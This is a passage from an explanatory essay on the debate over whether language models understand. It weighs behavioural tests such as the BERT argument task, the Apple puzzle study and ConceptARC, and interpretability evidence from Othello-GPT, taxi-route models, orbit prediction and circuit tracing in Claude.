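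Even documented bias can be hard to interpret. In the death-penalty experiment, supporters and opponents rated the quality of the same studies about 2.5 points apart on a 17-point scale. The gap could reflect wishful thinking, but the experimenters accepted that it can be reasonable to trust a study more when it fits what one already has good grounds to believe. Similarly, a sceptic who finds fault with a paper arguing that language models understand may be protecting a career or applying a sensible prior, and readers could not tell which from the criticism alone.

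Researchers who move between universities and AI companies could provide better evidence of whether a job affects opinion. A study could ask them before and after the move how likely they think it is that language models understand, and ask the same of colleagues who had read the same papers but did not move. If only those who moved changed their minds, the new job would be a plausible cause, although some might have taken it because their opinion was already changing.

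## Behavioural tests and how each side reads them

In a behavioural test, researchers examine a model's responses to questions or puzzles without looking at its internal workings. Such tests supply most of the results that sceptics and proponents argue about. Usually both sides accept the score but disagree about how strongly it counts as evidence for or against understanding. Sceptics tend to attribute high scores to shortcuts, while proponents tend to attribute low scores to the test conditions. Each kind of explanation has sometimes turned out to be right.

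### Cue words in an argument test

In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao tested BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, on its grasp of arguments. Each item gave a claim, a reason and two further statements, and BERT had to choose the statement that made the reason support the claim. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The reason supports the claim if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but not if they all do. BERT's best score was 77 per cent, three points below the average for people with no training in the task.

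Niven and Kao looked for cues in the wording and found that "not" and a few other common words appeared more often in the correct statement than in the wrong one. When they hid the claim and the reason, BERT still scored up to 71 per cent, although nobody can tell which statement is correct without knowing the claim. They then balanced the cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that a word in the correct statement in one copy was in the wrong statement in the other. BERT's best score on this version was 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

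Researchers call this shortcut learning. Relying on a cue word can reduce a model's errors in training just as comprehension can. Sceptics and proponents have little to argue about here, because Niven and Kao identified the shortcut, showed that it could produce most of the score, and then removed it. But we can infer little about current models from this result, because BERT had trained on about 1,200 items from the same collection, which contained the same cues. Testers now usually give chatbots a test without training them on it first, so they have less chance to pick up its cues, although their training data may include a published test and its answers from the web.

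Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. BERT performed well without the competence. The reverse also happens, as when a fluent French speaker fails an oral exam because of a bad telephone line. The recent disputes are mostly about which of these has happened.

### Models that define a concept and misuse it

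*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they define. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades made to look like real villages.

An exam covers only a tiny part of a subject, yet a student who passes a good one has usually understood the subject. Mancoridis and colleagues think this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will define haikus incorrectly and then make the same mistake when writing them.

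"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text, such as a poem or a definition, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that any person whose interpretation agrees with f* on all of S also agrees with f* everywhere else. An exam built from keystones therefore catches every human misunderstanding. But a model might have an interpretation that no person would hold, which agrees with f* on S but differs elsewhere, and it would then pass the exam without understanding the concept.

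Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that could define a concept correctly could also use it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94 per cent of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly. The average failure rates were 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The researchers had doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1, so a rate of 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 28 examples in every 100. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

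A sceptic concludes that the models had memorised the definitions but lacked the concepts. A proponent can answer that the models had most of each concept, since they classified 72% of the examples correctly. Some failures may also have a narrower cause. A model receives tokens rather than sounds, so a task about rhyme or syllables is harder for it than for someone who can say the words aloud.

The two sides disagree about whether being able to define a concept should guarantee being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that it does for people, though they admit that a student who can state the quadratic formula may still need to apply it a few times before anyone is convinced the student understands it. When they added correct classifications to the keystone set, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. They answer the objection that people would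 fail these tasks too by giving examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. A human score on the same questions would be a stronger reply. Some questions were about whether a Reddit post showed a certain psychological bias, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. An ordinary person who can define the sunk cost fallacy might often disagree with them.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models gave consistent answers. They asked each model to produce an example of a concept and later, in a separate query, to judge whether it was one. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance level, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was no better overall than the other models at using the concepts. Its mistakes therefore look more like stable misunderstandings, which people also have, than like the incoherence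 that Mancoridis and colleagues emphasise.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat with the models of late 2026. In the closest recent test, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) falsified definitions of technical terms, for example by leaving out part of the definition, and checked whether models noticed. No model noticed the problem in 69 of the falsified definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model mentioned the gap in its written steps and still accepted the definition. A sceptic would say that the familiar wording had overridden the analysis. A proponent could say that a cooperative reader also fills in small gaps in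 a definition they already know. To decide between these readings, someone would have to find out how many of the same gaps software engineers miss.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published the most disputed of these tests. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

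On the easiest versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder versions, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this happened at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. When the experimenters put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

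The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called the failure "truly embarrassing" because an AI program had solved the puzzle in 1957 and code for it is widely available online. He takes it as support for his view, held since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but break down outside it. He also quotes Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, who said the argument rested on the models' failure to follow a procedure they had been given, not on their having limits, which people have too.

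#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. According to a passage that Kellogg quotes in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Lawsen meant the reply as satire, and the language model Claude Opus wrote most of it. The reply's objections still need an answer, though some are stronger than others.

The best objection to the experiment concerns the River Crossing puzzle. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the experimenters had marked models as failing on puzzles that can't be solved. Both sides can accept this objection because it is mathematical. But it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a version that has an 11-move solution.

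Lawsen also argued that the models stopped because a full list of moves would be too long. One output read, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At Lawsen's estimate of about ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and Claude's limit was 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models misjudge how much room they have. That could explain answers that break off, but not the many answers in which Shojaee and colleagues found illegal moves.

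Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though he ran only a few trials. Lawsen concluded that the models understood the puzzle and that the original test had measured "typing". A sceptic can cite Marcus's remark about code on the web and reply that a model could have memorised the program.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested some of these explanations with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, to remove length as an obstacle, and the model still began to fail at about eight disks. When they used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it could solve them with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where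 very few sequences of moves work. Test conditions therefore explained much of the failure on River Crossing, but they explained the failure on the Tower of Hanoi only partly, if at all.

#### Slips and hard steps

Proponents also argue that failures on long puzzles can come from small errors adding up. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets T tokens in a row right with probability p^T, which is about 37 per cent when p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000. A model could therefore know how to solve a puzzle and still usually fail.

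If the errors are random slips, running each step several times and taking the majority answer should remove nearly all of them. This worked for the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), where a program split the puzzle into single moves and had models vote on each one. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves.

Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, gave a different result. The player swaps two rows of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping them. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) supplied the strategy and asked models for one move at a time. The models made almost no errors on most moves but got a few particular ones wrong more than half the time, so majority voting confirmed the mistake. The hard moves differed from model to model. When Pushkin and Abbé let the models look several moves ahead at points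 where their answers disagreed, most of the problem went away. GPT-5.2 then solved the puzzle at size 17, which takes 323 moves, in 80 per cent of runs.

So the comparison with a typist fits one puzzle but not another. Sceptics can point out that in both studies an outside program tracked the moves and decided which answers to accept, while proponents can point out that the models supplied every move.

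#### What the puzzles should measure

Even if both sides accept all of this, they may still disagree about whether understanding a long procedure includes carrying it out without error. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues for the proponents that it is odd to demand of reasoning models what most people couldn't do flawlessly either. Marcus admits that many people fail with eight disks, but he replies that they fail for lack of memory, whereas a machine has gigabytes of it. He adds that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. Reliability is a reasonable standard for a machine that people will depend on, but not for understanding, since a person who loses track at the eighth disk may understand the puzzle perfectly well.

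A sceptic can also reject the test and keep the sceptical conclusion. The blogger Sean Goedecke doesn't believe language models are on the path to superintelligence, but writes of the Apple paper, "I still don't like this paper very much".

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the original Hanoi test, with the whole solution in one answer, on the models of late 2026, but results on other puzzles have changed quickly. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), three leading models solved none of the hard puzzles in three collections in April 2026. By October Claude Opus 5.5 could solve 54 per cent of a sample of 50 very hard Sudokus, all of a sample of "Snowflake" puzzles and 26 per cent of a sample of mazes, so the April zeros did not reflect a fundamental barrier. In 14 of its 23 Sudoku failures, it reached the limit on output before giving an answer. Output limits clearly matter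 here, although they explained little about the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks.

### Right answers from an unintended rule

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to measure a humanlike ability to reason with basic notions such as objects and number. In 2024 the best program in a public competition solved about 54 per cent of a private set. Soon afterwards an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76 to 88 per cent of a different set, depending on how much computing it used. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough.

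Melanie Mitchell and colleagues made a simpler collection, ConceptARC, to test whether a solver has grasped particular concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reported that people did far better than machines. Later that year, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) still found a large gap between people and GPT-4.

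Two years later the gap in scores had closed. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, 2025) reports that o3 produced the correct grid for 77 per cent of the 480 tasks, compared with 73 per cent for people. But the team also asked each solver to state the rule. In one task the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle of a row. Models received the colours as arbitrary digits from 0 to 9. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the digits that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fits all the examples and happens to give the correct answer, but it does not use the colours' positions in the row.

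When o3 could run computer code, which hardly changed its score, about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent for people. The true gap could be smaller, because the team couldn't classify the rules behind another 19 per cent or so of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be about 26 per cent. That is unlikely, since people's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules did. People also saw pictures instead of digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but nobody has tested this.

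Some of the study's scores were too generous, but the scores on tasks shown as pictures understated what the models had worked out. Even with computer code to help, o3 got only 29 per cent of the grids right, but it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 6 and 24 per cent. One reason for the gap is that the models often misjudged the size of the grid, which has little to do with grasping the rule.

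A sceptic takes the 27 per cent as evidence that high scores on ARC don't show humanlike abstraction. A proponent can answer that most of o3's correct grids came with the intended rule, and that an unusual rule still counts as a rule if it works. They disagree about whether a solver ought to find the designers' rule. Beger and colleagues argue that models need to share people's concepts if they are to generalise as people do and explain themselves to people, but they don't call the unintended rules incorrect.

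All three models now have successors. Several members of the same team took part in a larger test, published in November 2026. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) used 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test grids instead of three. It tested only models whose parameters anyone can download, which lag some months behind the best models. Qwen3.5-27B scored highest, solving 63.5 per cent of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids in less than 24 per cent of the tasks.

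How damaging that drop is depends on what it is compared with. If a model had a 63.5 per cent chance on every grid regardless of the task, it would get all ten right in only about 1 per cent of tasks. If it either knew a task's rule and applied it without error or didn't know it at all, it would get all ten right in 63.5 per cent of tasks. The actual result lies between these, which suggests that the model grasps some rules reliably and many others unreliably. Mondorf and colleagues draw a fairly favourable conclusion, that models form stable abstractions of operations such as recolouring and moving objects. They base it mainly on the models' internal representations, and the scores alone would not have supported it.

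Mitchell remains sceptical. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that dealing with new situations takes something like a collection of world models and the ability to draw analogies, and that she doesn't think language models have this yet. But she is agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, and she thinks people's generality comes more from living among others than from their individual minds. In the August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, she described AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by nonhuman means and argued that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. Her scepticism is therefore partly about the tests, and someone who shares it shouldn't be much persuaded by a high score on an existing test but should be persuaded by success on a better one.

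### When it is fair to explain a result away

Millière and Rathkopf object to judging models by human standards without good reason, which they call anthropocentric bias. They describe two forms. "Auxiliary oversight" means overlooking an obstacle that makes a model fail a test even though it has the ability being tested. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means refusing to count a model's way of solving a problem as real competence just because people solve it differently.

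The charge of auxiliary oversight is sound where someone has shown that the obstacle exists and matters. The clearest case is River Crossing with six pairs, which is provably unsolvable. Pictures of grids are another, because the rules the models stated show that they had often worked out more than their answers revealed. The charge is weaker where a test has contradicted it. Models still failed the Tower of Hanoi when asked for only a few moves at a time, so length was not the whole problem.

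It is harder to show that an objection is mechanistic chauvinism, because a strange method may also be a worse one. The grid puzzles can test this. If the experimenters shuffle which digit stands for which colour, a rule that depends on the digit for red will fail, whereas a rule that correctly describes the transformation in terms of rows and cells will still work. In preliminary experiments on two versions of ARC, Beger and colleagues found signs that models rely too heavily on the standard digits. To that extent, their objection is about how well the rules generalise, and the charge of chauvinism doesn't apply. If a model's unusual rules still worked after such changes, a sceptic would need another reason to dismiss them.

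Sceptics have the same obligation when they attribute a model's success to shortcuts. Niven and Kao met it by identifying the cue words and balancing them. A model may plausibly have memorised its program for the Tower of Hanoi, but that claim also needs testing. A tester could invent a puzzle with new rules and ask the model for a program that solves it. If models wrote working programs for many such puzzles, memory of the original would no longer be a good explanation.

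Either side can also use its explanation to dismiss any unwelcome result. A sceptic may attribute every success to a shortcut without identifying the shortcut or a test on which it would fail. A proponent may blame every failure on the prompt without producing a better one. Both are in effect giving the test a likelihood ratio of 1, which means treating its result as equally likely whether or not the model understands.

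There is no sharp line between a fair explanation and an excuse, because checks take time. It was reasonable for Lawsen to suggest that output limits were to blame, since nobody had yet tried the puzzle a few moves at a time. It would be less reasonable to repeat the suggestion about eight disks now without addressing the result of that later test. The same applies to a sceptic who cites the River Crossing scores for six or more pairs.

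### The same errors in people and animals

Psychologists have faced both problems for more than a century with subjects who can't explain themselves. Mitchell proposes borrowing the methods they developed for babies and animals, and Quanta's introduction to her interview mentions a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The horse, Clever Hans, tapped out answers with a hoof. Like Niven and Kao, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst identified the cue and removed it. He found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight, and concluded that the horse was reacting to tiny movements questioners made without realising it.

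Gibbons are an example of the opposite error. They were thought to be poor at tool problems, partly because they failed to pull in food with strings that lay flat on the ground. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck raised the strings so that the gibbons could grasp them with their long, hooked fingers, and they solved the problem. His explanation, that the gibbons had failed earlier because they couldn't pick up the flat strings, was a good one because he tested it.

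Testers are usually more lenient with people than with models. Few would conclude from one slip in arithmetic that an adult doesn't understand addition, because the adult would probably notice the mistake if someone pointed it out. Yet researchers have used single mistakes as evidence against models. In *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, Saba (2024) gave a model a text in which Mary tells her friends something about Madrid. The model inferred that she had told them something about the capital of Spain. Saba counts this as a failure of understanding because Mary may not know that Madrid is the capital. But many people would accept the inference, because they would take it to be about the city and not about how Mary thinks of the city. Saba concludes from a series of such answers that models don't truly understand language. Without people's answers to the same questions, it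 is hard to know how many of the model's answers should count as mistakes.

One sound reason for the leniency is that people have similar brains and similar childhoods, so a tester who has seen thousands of adults learn to add can assume a good deal about the next one. Testers can't assume as much about a language model, and to that extent Mancoridis and colleagues' argument about exams is sound. But the same caution applies to failures. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models fail at different moves of the same puzzle, so one model's failure is weak evidence about another model, and weaker still about one released a year later.

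## Evidence from inside the models

A correct answer may come from a general rule, a shortcut or the memory of something similar, and researchers often can't tell which from the answer alone. They can also examine the network that produced it, recording every number it computes and changing any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Working out what the numbers stand for is harder.

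### Reading a network and editing it

A network processes its input in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers test whether the activations contain a piece of information by training a probe, a small separate program, to predict it from them. If a probe can predict from the activations alone which city a sentence is about, the activations must contain information about the city.

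The network may still not use the information that a probe finds in it. Similarly, a recording of a phone call can reveal that it was raining even if neither speaker paid attention to the rain. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself from information that the network merely passes along. Researchers check for this by applying the same kind of probe to an untrained network, whose parameters are random.

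An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers alter the activations partway through the calculation, for example so that they encode Rome instead of Paris, and then let the network finish. If it now gives the answer that would be right for Rome, it was using the information they edited. Random damage could also change the answer, but would rarely produce that exact one. A successful intervention therefore has a much higher likelihood ratio than a successful probe, because a probe is fairly likely to succeed whether or not the network uses the information.

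### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of the squares played, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules.

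In new games, the move the model ranked highest was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that began with one particular opening move. This copy had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with about 26 per cent for probes of an untrained network. Next, they edited the activations to change a probe's output for a single square, a change that altered the set of legal moves. Over 1,000 positions, the model's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors when judged against the edited board, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the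 model can't have been recalling those positions from games it had seen.

Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, and these got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes worked if they classified discs by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of by colour. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

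Li and colleagues presented their experiment partly as a response to the idea that such models learn only "surface statistics", and cited Bender and Koller as a source of philosophical doubt about training on sequences. Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample to the first idea. It bears less on Bender and Koller's argument, because the moves of an Othello game determine the board, whereas in their view a text doesn't determine what its writer meant.

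### The taxi model's map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that a high rate of legal moves is poor evidence of a world model. They imagined a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move because columns are rarely full, even though it has no information about the board.

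"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (2024) proposed stricter tests and applied them to models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". One model learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest under randomly altered distances, and one from random wandering. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn. The first also found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

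Their main test compared two different routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a map from the routes generated by the model trained on random trips. It contained impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain the impossible streets. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

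GPT-4 showed a similar pattern on puzzles about seating three people. It solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible, and it scored 0.21.

None of these tests of the map looked inside the networks. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) did, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, and came to a different conclusion about the random-wandering model. They could read the taxi's position from the model's activations at nearly every intersection, and they recovered about 89 per cent of the connecting streets with a probe. They then edited the encoded position so that the taxi seemed to be at another intersection next to its destination. The model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without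 the edit, and chose it 8 per cent of the time when they used a random intersection instead.

The model's map was good, but it made illegal turns when it lost track of its position. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. On long rides that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakened and the pattern for another intersection could replace it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

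The other two models were different. The table combines Vafa and colleagues' results with the share of intersections at which Beckmann and colleagues could read the position with at least 90 per cent accuracy. For the detours, Vafa and colleagues gave each turn a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by the legal turn the model ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same-place test (1 = perfect) | Valid routes with detours | Intersections read reliably |
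|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 6% | 13% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | about 100% | 0.05 | 4% | 17% |
| Random wandering | about 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

So Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right about two of the three models, and their tests ranked the random-wandering model well above the others. The remaining disagreement about that model is partly about wording. Vafa and colleagues say a model has recovered the map only if it produces all the valid routes and no others, so a model that makes illegal turns has not recovered it, however good its internal map. Beckmann and colleagues ask instead what the network represents and whether it uses that representation. If both teams dropped the phrase "has a map", they could agree that this model makes illegal turns, but why it makes them would still be a factual question. The repair supports Beckmann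 and colleagues' answer, because pointing the model to the right place on a bad map shouldn't have helped much.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts the movements of planets has learned the law of gravity. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect).

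Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. The team trained the network further on such examples, then had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance made no difference. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions.

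The team also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial language models. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law had presumably appeared many times in the models' training data. The test was small. The prompt also didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to connect the task to the law.

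Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the original failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. The network therefore started training with no information about which positions were close together, and it never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues instead used plain coordinates, with some random noise to make the network more robust. When a network could use the last 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it could use only the last two, the reverse was true. They call the first network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

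A proponent can conclude that the earlier failure came from the design of one experiment, not from a limit of neural networks. A sceptic can reply that Liu and colleagues restricted the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. Without that restriction, the network learned ellipses, which gave better predictions. Their evidence for the force also comes from probes, so it doesn't establish that the network used the force to predict the next position. Both sides should accept that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the underlying law. Whether ellipses count as a world model depends on how deep one thinks a world model must be.

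### Tracing a diagnosis through Claude

Each of the networks examined in these experiments does a single job. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced calculations inside a general-purpose language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Queloz and Beckmann describe one of these calculations in detail. Lindsey's team told Claude about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to check for, and Claude's leading answer was visual disturbances.

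That is a good answer because the case suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight. The prompt didn't name the disease. Claude might have gone from the listed symptoms to the disease and from there to its other symptoms, or straight from the words in the prompt to a phrase that often appears near them.

Single units in a network usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes the calculation hard to follow. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the first one's calculations using units called features, each of which tends to stand for one recognisable thing. Only a few features are active at any time. The researchers then calculated how strongly each feature activated later ones and discarded the less important of the millions of connections. In the remaining diagram, features for the woman's condition activated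 features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were also active.

The team tested the diagram by suppressing the preeclampsia feature, and Claude's leading answer changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. This is hard to explain if Claude went straight from the words in the prompt to the answer.

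However, this evidence covers only one prompt, and the second network only approximates the first. A sceptic might add that Claude learned the link between preeclampsia and eyesight from text, so it just made two associations between words instead of one. But medical students also learn much of this from books, so the source of the link can't settle whether Claude understands it, unless one already thinks that text can't teach that understanding.

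### Many mechanisms behind one answer

The diagram simplifies the calculation by labeling a group of features with similar roles as one preeclampsia feature. Queloz and Beckmann think language models usually reach an answer through many mechanisms of uneven quality. They compare these mechanisms to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. Some jurors are experts and some are guessing, but the jury delivers one verdict.

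When Claude adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92, while another works out from the last digits that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it did the sum, Claude describes the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying, which is not the method it used.

Other mechanisms are more general. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, uses the same 28 units for ordinary addition and for questions about months. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 to 6, gets 14 and converts this to February. By contrast, researchers trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were favourable and found that it relied partly on the actors' names. Changing a name often reversed its verdict.

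Good and bad mechanisms can also compete within one model. Rai and colleagues (2025) studied language models that made mistakes when closing brackets. The models contained reliable mechanisms for the task, but less reliable ones outweighed them. Amplifying the reliable ones could raise accuracy from almost zero to nearly 100 per cent.

If Queloz and Beckmann are right, a sceptic can't conclude from a wrong answer that a model has no sound mechanism for the task. Other mechanisms may have overridden the sound one, or the model may have applied it to the wrong place, as with the taxi. Finding a crude rule of thumb doesn't rule out understanding either, because several crude rules may combine into a reliable method.

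Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it correctly applies mechanisms that reflect the relevant structure of the subject, and those mechanisms determine its answer. The proposal turns a yes-or-no dispute into a series of questions about particular tasks. It also gives proponents a new excuse, because they could blame any failure on other mechanisms overriding a good one. They can justify that claim as Rai and colleagues did, by finding the good mechanism and showing that the model succeeds when that mechanism is stronger.

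### How far the findings extend to the largest models

Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than today's best. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used somewhat larger ones, including Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B. They were testing a proposed indicator of consciousness, but their method is also relevant to how models settle on an answer. For instance, they told a model that according to Encyclopedia Britannica the capital of France is New York, and then asked it for the capital.

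While the model reasoned, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how easily they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from its activations. Crediting the false claim to an encyclopedia made "New York" easier to decode than crediting it to an anonymous Reddit post did. Amplifying one of the two answers steered the model's final choice in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task. The researchers call these internal states beliefs, but they mean only representations that guide the response, so a sceptic could accept every measurement and still object to the term.

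Outside researchers can do such experiments only on models whose parameters are public. For the leading commercial models, they depend on what the companies publish. Queloz and Beckmann note that companies' reports on new models increasingly include findings about internal features and circuits. They also argue that if small models can form sound mechanisms, larger ones should too. That is reasonable, but a larger model won't necessarily use its mechanisms more reliably. Among Beckmann and colleagues' taxi models trained on random wandering, a smaller one lost its place about a third as often as the largest, although both had good maps. Keller and Eisenmann, who are sympathetic to the idea of machine cognition, write that methods for explaining models still fall far short of accounting for all their behaviour.

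### Whether a world model is enough

If researchers found a faithful world model in a leading system and showed that the system used it, some people would take that as proof of understanding. The AI researcher Andrew Ng drew this kind of conclusion from Othello-GPT in 2023, and Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, cite him as one of several people who connect world models with understanding. They define a world model as an internal representation of objects, their states and the rules by which these change. They argue that having one isn't enough for understanding, though they don't deny that AI systems could understand.

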